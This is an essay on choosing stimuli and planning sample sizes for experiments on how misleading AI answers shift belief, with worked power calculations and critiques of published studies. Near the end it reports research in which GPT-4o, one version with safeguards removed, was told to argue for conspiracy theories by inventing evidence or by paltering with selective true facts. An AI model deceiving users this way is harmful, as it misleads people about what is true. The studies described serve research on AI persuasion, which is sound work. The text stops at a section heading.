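The usual advice is to use more items. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, recent simulations suggest that an experiment may need more than 100 items to detect smaller effects. Participants tire long before that, so one solution is to show each person only some of the items, as the quiz did with its 54 questions.

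Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis think this advice serves the wrong goal, and in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) they propose new ways of choosing items and reporting results. Simonsohn explains the reasoning in *Stimulus Plots* (2025), a blog post about the article. Researchers have mostly worried about external validity, here meaning whether untested items would show an effect of similar size. He thinks they should worry instead about internal validity, meaning whether the tested items have their effect for the reason the researcher thinks. For that purpose, five to ten items can be more than enough if the researcher chooses them carefully and looks at the result for each one.

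Simonsohn says psychologists have been getting this wrong for at least 60 years, since Coleman and then Clark made generalising to other items the goal. That is a little unfair to Wells and Windschitl, who stressed in 1999 that a poor sample of material can also leave it unclear what an experiment has manipulated. But nearly all the methods that came after Clark calculate an average and its standard error, and researchers can't tell from either number that an effect has the wrong cause.

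### When is it acceptable to reveal a secret?

The blog post's first example is a 2022 study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. The study used 20 pairs of vignettes, short stories in which a person acts on purpose in one version and not in the other. In one pair, Ross either brings illegal drugs to a party and takes them, or goes to the party determined not to take any but gives in when a friend offers him some.

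The average ratings were 2.55 and 3.20, and the difference was significant in a mixed model (p < 0.001). The study used 20 pairs and a mixed model, which is the kind of design methodologists usually ask for.

Simonsohn and his colleagues then looked at each pair separately. Eleven of the 20 showed a significant effect. In nearly half of the pairs, people found intentional and unintentional acts about equally acceptable to reveal. If the other nine effects averaged zero, the 11 significant ones must have averaged about 1.2 points to produce an overall difference of 0.65.

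The largest effect came from a story in which John cuts himself, either to deal with emotional pain or while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the intentional cutting to get John help rather than to punish wrongdoing. The smallest effect, which went in the opposite direction, came from a story in which Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets after either keeping them secret for months or forgetting to put the date on their shared calendar. Neither version is immoral, and planning a surprise is a nice thing to do.

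Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation, and they need testing on new vignettes. Some pair always has the largest effect, and a reader can nearly always find something odd about it afterwards. John's story is a good candidate for a follow-up because its explanation predicts that other stories in which an intentional act is a sign of distress will also produce large effects.

Experiments on misleading AI outputs could easily contain a story like John's. Suppose a misleading answer about a vaccine describes a child's death and the accurate answer contains no story. Participants might worry more because of the child, and perhaps a true story would have worried them just as much. An average over 20 topics would include this effect, and readers couldn't detect the problem from the average.

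### How a stimulus plot separates chance from real differences

Finding 11 significant pairs out of 20 doesn't prove that the effect varied. If all 20 pairs had the same true effect and each test had 55% power, about 11 would be significant. To find out whether the effect differs between pairs, the researcher has to compare the spread of the pairs' effects with the spread expected by chance.

A stimulus plot has two panels. One shows each item's average rating in each condition. The other shows the difference between those averages for each item, sorted from the smallest effect to the largest. A line on the second panel shows the effects we would expect if every item had the same true effect.

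The expected line slopes upwards, which surprises many people. Simonsohn explains it with coin flips. If five people each flip a coin 20 times, each should get 10 heads on average, but all five are unlikely to get exactly 10. The person with the fewest heads will average about 7.4, and the others, in order, about 8.9, 10, 11.1 and 12.6. Sorted from lowest to highest, these chance differences form a rising line. The line gets flatter as the sample for each item grows, because each estimated effect is then closer to its true value.

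A researcher can calculate the line with a formula or a simulation. The simulation gives every item the same true effect, adds random error of the size found in the data, sorts the results, and repeats this many times. The average of the smallest values is the first point on the line, the average of the second-smallest values is the next, and so on.

In a hypothetical experiment, ten headlines each have a misleading and an accurate answer. For each headline, 200 people read one answer and 200 read the other. With a standard deviation of 25 points, each headline's effect has a standard error of 2.5 points. The average effect is 5 points.

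| Headline, from smallest to largest effect | Expected if all true effects are equal | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 23 |

The largest effect would exceed 12 points by chance in only about one in 40 experiments, so an effect of 23 points is almost certainly not due to chance. Two headlines account for 35 of the 50 points in the last column, and the other eight average less than 2.

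A mixed model of these data would report an average effect of 5 points and a standard deviation of about 7 for the item slopes. Both numbers are reasonable, but they suggest a symmetrical spread around 5, because the model assumes a bell-shaped distribution. Simonsohn objects that there is no reason for true effects to follow one. A reader who saw only the model's output would probably picture ten moderately misleading answers, whereas the plot would lead them to read the answers to headlines 9 and 10.

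### Large effects behind an average of zero

An average can also hide effects that cancel each other out. Simonsohn's second example is a 2023 study in which 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from sets of photographs. White people were chosen more often when they stood in an expansive "power pose", but for Black people the average difference was one percentage point (23% against 22%). The paper concluded that poses did not influence willingness to interact with Black people.

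The results for individual photographs look very different. One Black man was chosen 47% of the time in a constrictive pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one. About half of the differences for Black partners were significant, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 12.7 percentage points. Simonsohn takes this as evidence against the paper's conclusion.

Part of the 12.7 points is noise. If about half of the students saw each person in each pose, chance alone would produce an average difference of six or seven points. But chance would make only about 5% of the differences significant, and half of them were, so many of the differences are probably real.

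The pose may not have caused these gaps, because each comparison involves two photographs of one man, which may also differ in his expression, the lighting or the angle. A 34-point gap shows that students strongly preferred one photograph to the other. Simonsohn and his colleagues asked for the photographs so they could check for such differences, but did not receive them. He considers the results uninterpretable as published.

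For the same reason, a researcher who finds that a misleading answer moved people *towards* the truth on one topic shouldn't conclude that deception backfires there. The answer may have been badly written. Testing a second misleading answer on the same topic would help to show whether the result came from the topic or the text.

### A flaw that every item shares

A stimulus plot is good for finding a problem that affects a few items, but it cannot reveal one that affects all of them equally, because the results will then look consistent across items.

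*On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* (Brauer and Kennedy, 2023) discusses an experiment that may have had this problem. In 2009, Song and Schwarz tested whether people consider things riskier when their names are hard to pronounce. They invented 16 names for food additives and, after a pilot study, kept the five easiest and the five hardest. Participants rated the hard names as more harmful, and the result held up in a second study with the same names.

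In 2017 Bahník and Vranka repeated the experiment. They found the same effect with the original ten names, but pronunciation made no difference with 50 new names that they generated by a standardised procedure. They also found no effect for the names of criminals, cities in wartime Syria or Turkish beach resorts.

Brauer and Kennedy suggest that Song and Schwarz may have unconsciously invented hard-to-pronounce names that also sounded dangerous. If all five names sounded dangerous, each would have scored high, and a plot of the results would have looked reassuring. Repeating the study with the same names could not reveal the problem either.

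This case counts against a simple reading of "five to ten items can be enough", since the original experiment had ten. But the number of names was probably not the main problem. If Song and Schwarz had invented 50 names in the same way, all the hard ones might have sounded dangerous. The improvement came from a procedure that left less room for the researchers' intuition.

### Choosing items by Mix-and-Match

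Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis describe the usual selection of items in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and irreproducible. Their alternative, Mix-and-Match, is a form of stratified sampling in which the researcher divides the possible items into groups and takes some from each, following rules that another team could repeat. They also provide a form on which researchers disclose how they chose their items.

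Suppose a researcher thinks that AI answers mislead people because their content is false, and not because they are longer, more vivid or more confident than accurate answers. An experiment along these lines could work as follows:

1. **List the rival explanations.** Besides length, vividness and confidence, the effect might depend on one type of falsehood or one emotional topic.
2. **Choose the strata.** The researcher picks six topics (say medicine, law, history, diet, money and politics), three types of falsehood (an invented fact, a true but misleading selection of facts, and a faulty inference), and two lengths.
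3. **Find candidates by rule.** For each topic, the researcher lists every question on a public question-and-answer site that meets fixed criteria, instead of inventing questions.
4. **Draw at random within each stratum.** A recorded random seed lets anyone repeat the draw.
5. **Write a matching accurate answer.** It should have about the same length, tone and number of figures as the misleading one, so that the two differ as little as possible in anything but their truth.
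6. **Check the match.** People who don't know the hypothesis rate both answers for vividness and confidence. If they rate the misleading answers as more vivid, the researcher rewrites them before collecting any data on belief.
7. **Publish the rules, the candidates and the reasons for any rejections.**

Mixing topics and falsehoods makes it unlikely that one peculiarity explains every result, and matching removes differences within each pair. Song and Schwarz did not match their names in either way, since nobody checked whether the hard-to-pronounce ones sounded more dangerous.

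Crossing six topics, three types of falsehood and two lengths gives 36 combinations, or 72 answers if each false answer has an accurate version. Each additional feature with two levels doubles the total. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, gives an example in which seven features with two levels each make 128 combinations. It also describes fractional designs, which use only a balanced subset of the combinations.

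In this experiment, 18 pairs would be enough. For three randomly chosen topics, the invented fact and the faulty inference get short answers and the misleading selection gets a long one. For the other three topics, the lengths are reversed. Each type of falsehood then appears on every topic, and each combination of type and length appears on three topics. The drawback is that if certain falsehoods work better on certain topics, the difference could look like an effect of length.

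Even six pairs, one per topic, can cover every combination of type and length once. Six pairs are too few to show which type of falsehood works best, but they are enough to test whether misleading answers have an effect that none of the listed features can explain. If all six pairs show a clear shift in the same direction, an emotional topic or a long answer cannot be the whole explanation. Any remaining explanation would have to apply to all six pairs, and the matching is meant to rule out such explanations.

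### Are hand-picked items a random sample?

Tal Yarkoni's article *The generalizability crisis* argued that psychologists' general claims usually go far beyond what their statistics support. It recommended treating more features of a study, including its items, as random factors. Critics objected that a random effect assumes the items are drawn at random from some population, but researchers nearly always choose or write them on purpose.

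The objection matters because a mixed model accounts only for chance variation in which topics are sampled. If a researcher tends to choose topics on which misleading answers work unusually well, adding more topics of the same sort only gives a more precise estimate of an inflated effect, as in the earlier example of keeping the best 20 of 200 answers.

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) defends the usual practice of modeling stimuli as a random effect, even when they aren't a fully random draw from all possible stimuli. It argues that the random effect merely reflects that the researcher could have chosen other stimuli. Researchers also model participants as a random effect, although they don't draw them at random from all people.

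This is a good reason to keep the random effect, because leaving it out doesn't remove the researcher's bias and adds false certainty about the items. But the defence leaves open which other items the result covers. Most naturally, they are the items the same researcher would have produced by the same method. If the method is "whatever came to mind", that population is of little interest to anyone else. A written procedure such as Mix-and-Match makes the population much easier to describe, even though its inventors were not aiming at generalisation.

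Choosing items carefully carries its own risk because it gives researchers more decisions to make. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* groups the choice of items with decisions about which participants to exclude and when to stop collecting data. Such decisions give researchers enough freedom to make even an impossible effect statistically significant. A researcher who rejects an item as "confounded" after seeing that it didn't work is using this freedom, perhaps in good faith. Researchers therefore have to reject items before collecting the data, or apply the rejections only to the next experiment.

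One remedy is to have people who don't know the hypothesis write the items, so they cannot favour ones that fit it, even unconsciously. For AI outputs, a language model can write the answers from a fixed prompt with little effort, but the researcher's expectations can still influence the prompt or the choice among drafts. It is safer to use the first draft that passes a check written in advance.

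Another remedy is to have two teams with opposite expectations each supply half of the items. If the effect appears in both halves, the choice of items probably doesn't explain it. If it appears in only one, the teams have found the source of their disagreement. This requires a fair number of items, though. With ten items per team and a standard deviation of 8 points in the effect across items, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so one team's items could look twice as misleading as the other's by chance.

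### Why answers mislead and how often they do

Brauer and Kennedy distinguish effects that *can be made to occur* from effects that *do occur*. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give a stranger electric shocks, demonstrated an effect of the first kind. Hardly anyone receives such an order in daily life, but the experiments showed how much obedience modest pressure can produce. Brauer and Kennedy value such work but think social psychology has too much of it. Drug researchers also start by finding molecules that have some effect under special conditions, but they then test whether the effect survives under more realistic ones.

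A claim about why a kind of answer misleads people is mostly a claim about what effects can be produced, so testing it requires controlled items. Simonsohn and his colleagues are right that a few good pairs are more useful than a hundred careless ones. If eight well-matched pairs on different topics all show that people believe a false answer more when it cites an invented study, the invented study very probably makes a difference. A larger random sample of ordinary replies would be a worse test, because replies with invented studies may also be longer and cover different subjects.

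Eight well-matched pairs provide almost no evidence of how much a deployed system misleads its users in practice. To estimate that, the researcher needs a probability sample, in which every output in the population has a known chance of being selected. Random selection also answers the objection about hand-picked items, because the items were drawn at random, as the mixed model assumes.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for this goal in the 1950s, saying that the material in an experiment should match how often people meet it in everyday life. His followers are still working on the problem, and the Brunswik Society (2026) has announced a workshop at Tilburg University on why representative sampling matters and how to achieve it. Nobody has a list to sample from for many kinds of everyday experience, but a chatbot's developer can sample from its logs.

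A simple random draw from the logs would be wasteful, because most replies to ordinary questions are probably accurate. Suppose an automatic checker flags 5% of replies as suspicious. The researcher draws 300 flagged and 300 unflagged replies and has experts check them all. If 30% of the flagged replies and 0.5% of the unflagged ones turn out to be misleading, the share for the whole system is

$$0.05 \times 30\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% \approx 2.0\%.$$

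Without the weights, the estimated share of misleading replies would be about 15% instead of 2%. The unflagged replies contribute only a quarter of the weighted estimate but most of its uncertainty, because 0.5% of 300 is only one or two replies. The researcher can then show the misleading replies to participants and measure how far their beliefs shift. If the average shift is 6 points, the system shifts belief by about 0.12 points per reply, which is 2% of 6. An experiment that used only misleading replies would measure the 6-point shift but not how often such replies occur.

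Outsiders have no access to the logs, so they have to collect or generate questions themselves. They can still draw at random from a large pool, but someone has to decide which questions it contains and how often each appears. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026), which deals with experiments comparing alternatives such as language models, treats this decision as part of the experimental set-up. In one of its examples, the starting position in a game is a random factor, and every position in a finite pool is equally likely.

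Giving every item an equal chance of selection is a poor choice for a chatbot if users ask about some subjects far more than others, though it is a natural choice for a game. Suppose a chatbot gives misleading replies to 6% of medical questions and 1% of all others. A pool that is half medical questions gives a rate of 3.5%, but if only one real question in 20 is medical, the true rate is 1.25%. A researcher who doesn't know the real proportions can report the two rates separately, so that anyone with better usage data can combine them.

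## A planned study of a three-point belief shift: how many answers and participants

Suppose a researcher has a large pool of questions that a chatbot answered misleadingly, and wants to know whether such answers shift belief by 3 points on average. For each question drawn from the pool, the researcher adds an accurate answer on the same claim. Each item is then one question with two answers, so a study with 100 items needs 200 answers.

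The study has *q* items and *N* participants. Each participant rates *m* of the items, half after reading the misleading answer and half after reading the accurate one. The researcher randomly assigns items and versions to participants, with each version of an item going to the same number of participants. The researcher has to choose *N*, *m* and *q*.

### Three sources of error

Each participant's estimated shift is the average of *m*/2 ratings after misleading answers minus the average of *m*/2 ratings after accurate ones. If individual ratings have a residual standard deviation of *s*, each average has a noise variance of 2*s*²/*m*, and their difference has a noise variance of 4*s*²/*m*. The effect of misleading answers also varies across participants, with a standard deviation of *P*, so one person's estimated shift has a total variance of *P*² + 4*s*²/*m*. Averaging over *N* people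 divides this variance by *N*.

Items add a third part. If *Q* is the standard deviation of the effect across items, the average effect of the *q* chosen items differs from the average in the whole pool with a variance of *Q*²/*q*. Altogether, the estimated shift has a variance of about

$$\frac{P^2}{N} + \frac{4s^2}{N m} + \frac{Q^2}{q}.$$

This is the formula used earlier to explain the standard errors in the headline experiment, with the number of ratings written as *N* × *m*. It ignores small imbalances in who rates what.

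Judd and colleagues give a version for what they call the counterbalanced design, which they had described in a 2014 paper with Westfall as first author. In that design everyone rates every item, so *m* equals *q*. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their slopes half as large as the effects here. Squaring their standard error and replacing each slope with half of *P* or *Q* gives the formula above. The coding also affects which variances a researcher should enter in their online power calculator. If the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across items, the slopes have a standard deviation of 4, so the researcher has to enter a variance of 16. Entering 64 would quadruple the item term and the number of items the study seems to need.

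### Why 20 items are too few

For illustration, let *P* = 10, *Q* = 8, *s* = 25 and *m* = 10. The variance becomes

$$\frac{100}{N} + \frac{250}{N} + \frac{64}{q} = \frac{350}{N} + \frac{64}{q}.$$

For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so detecting a three-point shift requires a standard error of about 1.07 points, or a variance of about 1.15.

With 20 items, the last term alone is 3.2, so the standard error would be 1.8 even with unlimited participants. The researcher would then know the effect of every tested item exactly and would have 20 numbers with a standard deviation of about 8. In an ordinary t-test, the average of 20 such numbers must be at least about 3.7 points to reach significance. Since the true shift is only 3 points, the study's power cannot exceed about 36%.

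This limit is the power ceiling, the highest power a study can reach with a given set of items, however many people it recruits. The ceiling depends only on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items differ. *P*, *s* and *m* affect how quickly power approaches the ceiling as more people take part.

| Items | Answers | Power ceiling | Participants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
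| 20 | 40 | 36% | impossible |
| 40 | 80 | 64% | impossible |
| 60 | 120 | 82% | 4,400 |
| 80 | 160 | 91% | 1,010 |
| 100 | 200 | 96% | 690 |
| 200 | 400 | over 99% | 420 |

The ceilings, including the 36%, come from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between items from the data. The numbers of participants come from a normal approximation, which treats that spread as known. Even with unlimited participants, the study needs at least 56 items by the normal approximation (64 divided by 1.15), or 58 by the t-distribution. The approximation is good with many items but poor near the minimum. With the t-distribution, the 100-item study needs about 700 participants instead of 690, but the 60-item study needs about 7,500 instead of 4,400.

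Increasing the number of items from 60 to 100 reduces the required sample by thousands of participants, while increasing it from 100 to 200 reduces the sample by only 270. Even with unlimited items, the study would need about 305 people. Detecting a shift of 1.5 points instead of 3 would quadruple the minimum number of items to 224 and the minimum number of people to about 1,220.

Judd and colleagues report that many researchers assume a study will have adequate power if it has enough participants. They cite a review of research on judging deception, in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 targets (their word for items). In one of their own examples, the effect is half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized. Each target belongs to only one condition, and differences between targets make up 30% of the variance. By their formula, power in this example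 cannot exceed about 20% with 8 targets or 70% with 32, however many participants the study has.

### Two answers to every question

Unlike that example, the planned study uses every item in both conditions, so differences in how believable the claims are cancel out.

The researcher could save work by writing only one answer per question, misleading for half of the questions and accurate for the rest. Differences in how believable the claims are would then no longer cancel out. If believability had a standard deviation of 15 points, the item term would rise from 64/*q* to 964/*q*, and the minimum number of items from 56 to about 840. Judd and colleagues advise crossing items with conditions whenever possible.

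Writing a second misleading answer to each question helps less than adding questions. *Q*² includes differences between topics as well as between texts, and a second text on the same question averages out only the latter. If 40 of the 64 units of variance come from topics and 24 from texts, 50 questions with two misleading answers each have an item term of (40 + 24/2)/50 = 1.04, while 100 questions with one each have an item term of 64/100 = 0.64.

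### How much do items differ?

*Q* has more influence on the plan than any other value the researcher has to guess:

| Items | Participants if *Q* = 4 | Participants if *Q* = 8 | Participants if *Q* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,010 | impossible | impossible |
| 60 | 400 | 4,400 | impossible |
| 100 | 350 | 690 | impossible |
| 150 | 340 | 490 | 1,880 |
| 200 | 330 | 420 | 820 |
| *Minimum number of items* | *14* | *56* | *126* |

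There is a good argument that a standard deviation of 8 is too high for an average effect of 3. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, an article on whether experiments should add people or trials, proposes that in most cognitive tasks everyone's true effect goes in the same direction. If so, a small average effect implies that people differ little. The same reasoning can apply to items. If effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 8, the misleading answer leaves people closer to the truth than the accurate one does on about 35% of items, which seems like a lot.

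But the effects need not follow a bell curve. If one misleading answer in ten shifts belief by 30 points and the rest do nothing, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 9, even though no answer backfires. This pattern is plausible for a chatbot whose errors are mostly unconvincing but occasionally very convincing. It also makes using a small set of answers riskier than the formula suggests, because a random draw of 20 would miss all the convincing ones about 12% of the time.

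The headline experiment provides a rough check on *Q*. Its deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 26 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effect seems to have varied by about 10 points across headlines. If the variation shrinks in proportion to the effect, *Q* would be close to 1 for an effect of 3 points, and a few items would be enough. If the variation comes mainly from quirks of wording that have little to do with the average effect, *Q* could easily be 8. One experiment isn't enough to tell which is true, so 8 is cautious but not extreme.

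### Getting *P*, *Q* and *s* from data

The best source is a published dataset from a similar experiment, with every rating labelled by participant and item. A mixed model with random slopes estimates all three values directly. (The output in an earlier example listed them as the two standard deviations for "deceptive" and the residual.)

Without a suitable dataset, the researcher can work out *P* from the spread of participants' individual results. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, describe the method. In one of their datasets, 38 people reacted to targets that appeared either where they were paying attention or somewhere else. The difference in reaction time between the two conditions had a standard deviation of 42 milliseconds across people. Single reactions by the same person varied by 151 milliseconds, and each person had completed at least 200 trials per condition.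 Subtracting the noise gives

$$\sqrt{42^2 - \frac{151^2}{200}} \approx 41,$$

so almost all the spread came from real differences between people.

Ten ratings per person leave far more noise. In the planned study, individual estimates would have a variance of about 350, of which 250 is noise and only 100 is *P*². A pilot study with 50 people would estimate that variance with a standard error of about 70, so *P* could plausibly be anything from 0 to about 15. This uncertainty matters only moderately. With 100 items, the study would need about 490 people if *P* were 0 and about 940 if it were 15.

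A pilot is a much worse guide to *Q*. Suppose it has 10 items and gives an estimate of 8. Even if the researcher knew each item's effect exactly, the true *Q* could be anywhere from 5.5 to 14.6, and the minimum number of items anywhere from 27 to 187. In a real pilot, the estimate of each item's effect is also noisy. If 40 people rate all 10 items, each of these estimates has a standard error of about 8 points, as large as the estimate of *Q*. A pilot is still useful for estimating *s* and finding confusing questions, but the researcher should consider a range of values when choosing *Q*.

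A rule of thumb cannot replace that choice. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 stimuli. In the planned study, 320 people would provide 1,600 ratings per condition. But if those ratings covered only 40 items, power could not exceed 64%, even with ten times as many ratings.

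With *Q* = 8 as the best guess, 150 items and 600 participants would be a reasonable plan, with about 85% power under the normal approximation. Power would fall to about 68% if *Q* is 12 and rise to 95% if *Q* is 4. Each of the 300 answers would have about 20 readers, which is enough for a good average but far too few to identify the most misleading answers.

### A baseline rating helps with people, not items

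Asking participants to rate each claim before they read the answer reduces *s*. If it cuts *s* from 25 to 15, as in the earlier example of small studies, the study with 100 items needs 375 people instead of 690. The minimum of 56 items stays the same because the item term does not include *s*.

Researchers have worried that people who have just given a rating will stick to it, or will guess what the study is about. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this by running six classic survey experiments with and without a first rating, using three samples totaling 13,163 American adults. The first rating made the measured effects slightly smaller on average, but the researchers still recommend it for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs this loss. They cite an earlier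 calculation that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations requires about 1,000 people without a first rating and 200 to 600 with one, depending on how closely the two ratings correlate.

A slight reduction in the effect matters more when a study is near its power ceiling. If the baseline rating reduced the measured shift from 3 points to 2.85, the minimum number of items would rise from 56 to 62, and the study with 100 items would need about 480 people. If the shift fell to 2.7, that study would need about 660 people, and nearly all the benefit of the baseline rating would be gone. A researcher with few items should therefore be more careful about adding a baseline rating than one with hundreds.

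### More ratings or more people

The researcher can also ask each participant for more than ten ratings. With 100 items, the formula gives:

| Ratings per participant | Participants for 80% power | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 20 | 440 | 8,900 |
| 50 | 300 | 14,800 |
| 100 | 250 | 24,700 |

Doubling the number of people halves both terms that contain *N*, while doubling the ratings per person halves only the noise term and so always helps less. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* reaches the same conclusion in general but adds that trials can replace people with little loss of power when the noise in single trials is the main problem. Baker and colleagues found that this noise was larger than the differences between people in all eight datasets they examined.

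At ten ratings per person, the planned study is in the same situation, with noise contributing 250 and differences between people 100. The two contributions are equal at 25 ratings, after which further ratings help little. In a gambling task that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, going from 5 to 40 trials per person cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 barely reduced it further.

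The formula also assumes that the 50th misleading answer works as well as the first. The quiz participants became more suspicious of Claude within ten questions, so long sessions are probably less useful than the table suggests. Participants in the reanalysed gambling task also changed, preferring the bad card decks early on and the good ones by the end. Ten ratings seem a sensible compromise, and five would be safer if the misleading answers are easy to spot.

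### Crossed items, blocks and planned missing data

If each person gives ten ratings, the researcher still has to decide how to assign items to people. In a fully crossed design, everyone rates the same ten items. This is simple, but power could not exceed about 19%, however many people took part.

At the other extreme, every participant gets ten items that nobody else sees. Judd and colleagues show that for a fixed number of responses per person, this design is always more powerful than giving everyone the same items. With the values above and a standard deviation of 15 points in believability, the study would need only about 390 people, but also 3,900 items. A language model could write that many answers in an afternoon, but checking that each one is misleading or accurate, as intended, would take much longer.

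Two designs in between are more practical. The researcher can divide the 100 items into ten blocks of ten and randomly assign about 69 people to each block. Or each participant can rate their own random ten of the 100 items. Statisticians call this planned missing data because the other 90 ratings are missing on purpose. In simulations reported in *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, power remained adequate even when a large share of the ratings was missing.

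The variance formula is about the same for blocks and for a separate random selection for each person, so the choice is practical. Blocks are easier to program, and the researcher can give each one a similar mix of topics. But the items in a block always appear together. If one answer is so absurd that readers stop trusting the AI system, it weakens the other misleading answers in its block for everyone who reads it first. A separate random selection for each person spreads that damage over all the items. It also makes individual items easier to compare, because the same people rate items from across the pool. With blocks, Judd and colleagues suggest adding the block to the model as a fixed factor and letting the effect differ between blocks.

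Ratings that are missing by design don't bias the results, because they are left out at random, but dropout can. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics helps people recognise false claims written by AI. About 15% of participants dropped out of the two long versions of the briefing, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished the long versions may have been more motivated.

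In the study, the researchers drew 80 claims at random from a set of 280 and divided them into four fixed blocks of 20, each with 7 true and 13 false claims. Each of the 749 participants rated one block. The outcome was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.39 after correction for multiple tests).

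The main test used one score per person, which treated the claims as fixed. This probably mattered little. With about 150 people per briefing, the difference between briefings has a standard error of about 0.18, counting only variation between people. If the briefing's effect varied by 0.3 points from claim to claim, including that variation would raise the standard error to 0.19. If everyone had rated the same batch of 20, the standard error would have been about 0.23. Giving people different batches therefore made the estimate a good deal more precise without adding ratings.

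The study had too few participants. With 150 people per group, an effect of the observed size, about 0.15 standard deviations, would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, even without the correction. For 80% power, each group would need about 700 participants. The 280 claims are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because they all concern the same eight news events.

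### Calculations that count only people

Many researchers plan their samples without an item term. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether warning people that a chatbot is biased against their party makes them resist its arguments. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk them out of one with truthful arguments. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger of two warnings, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

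The researchers planned for 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the persuasion they had seen in a pilot. They write that they have "no scientific justification for this number". They used a simulation to arrive at a recommended sample of 500 people per group, assuming that the first rating and other background information would explain half the variance in the second rating.

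The model explained only 16% of the variance, probably because only people who agreed at least moderately with the misconception could take part, so their first ratings hardly differed. The standard error was 0.056, and power for an effect of 0.15 was about 76% instead of 90%. The actual effect was larger, at 0.22, so the result was still clear.

The simulation also left out the topics. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave each topic its own term in the main regression. This accounts for differences in how hard the six misconceptions are to correct, but assumes that the warning works equally well on all of them. In a separate analysis, the warning had a strong effect on four topics and almost none on two, though the sample for each topic was too small to show whether the difference was real.

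To generalise to other misconceptions, the planned study would have had roughly the following power, assuming equally common topics and keeping the optimistic assumption about the first rating:

| Standard deviation of the warning's effect across topics | Power with 500 people per group | Power ceiling with six topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 86% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 83% |
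| 0.15 | 44% | 50% |

Because the observed effect was larger, the result could remain significant despite some variation across topics. If the effect varied by 0.10 across topics, the standard error would rise from 0.056 to about 0.07, and the result would still be significant. If it varied by 0.20, the result would be borderline. The warning therefore probably works on many misconceptions of this kind, but the published interval of 16% to 40% for the reduction in persuasion is too narrow for misconceptions in general.

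The warnings are also a small sample. Democrats and Republicans each saw one text per warning strength, and the stronger text included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party. It is reassuring that the weaker warning had a similar effect, but the two shared most of their wording. Testing more topics would not show whether a differently worded warning works as well.

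*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a calculation of the same kind. The researchers entered the expected effect, the number of conditions and one baseline score into G*Power, a popular free program, and got a sample size of 731 participants for five conditions and 95% power. The program's standard calculation for such a design doesn't take the number of texts as an input, so the result would have been the same with one text per condition or a hundred. That sample size is right for a conclusion about the texts in the study, but the researchers would also need a value for *Q* to draw a conclusion about what a model writes in general.

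## Conversations about conspiracy theories: when every participant gets a different text

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, every participant had a separate conversation with a model, so the results can't depend on a handful of passages. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. A model then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random, and participants rated their belief again.

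The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in Studies 1 and 2 but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in Study 3.

| Study | Model | Participants | Belief shift, arguing for | Belief shift, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | about −12 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | about +12 | about −13 |
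| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | about −11 |

The instruction to be accurate made a large difference, while OpenAI's safeguards made little. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.6 points to paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model can palter by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context.

The 4.6 points are an average over two kinds of conversation. GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the Study 3 conversations in which it was supposed to, and those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. The other 85% must have raised belief by about 8 points, so accurate arguments for a conspiracy theory were roughly two thirds as effective as unrestricted ones.

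Some of those 8 points may not reflect deception. The theories people named include the laboratory origin of COVID-19, which isn't clearly false, and an accurate argument for a theory that may be true isn't necessarily misleading. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to Study 2 or Study 3, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both studies, which suggests that the age difference mattered little.

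### What a new text for each participant solves and hides

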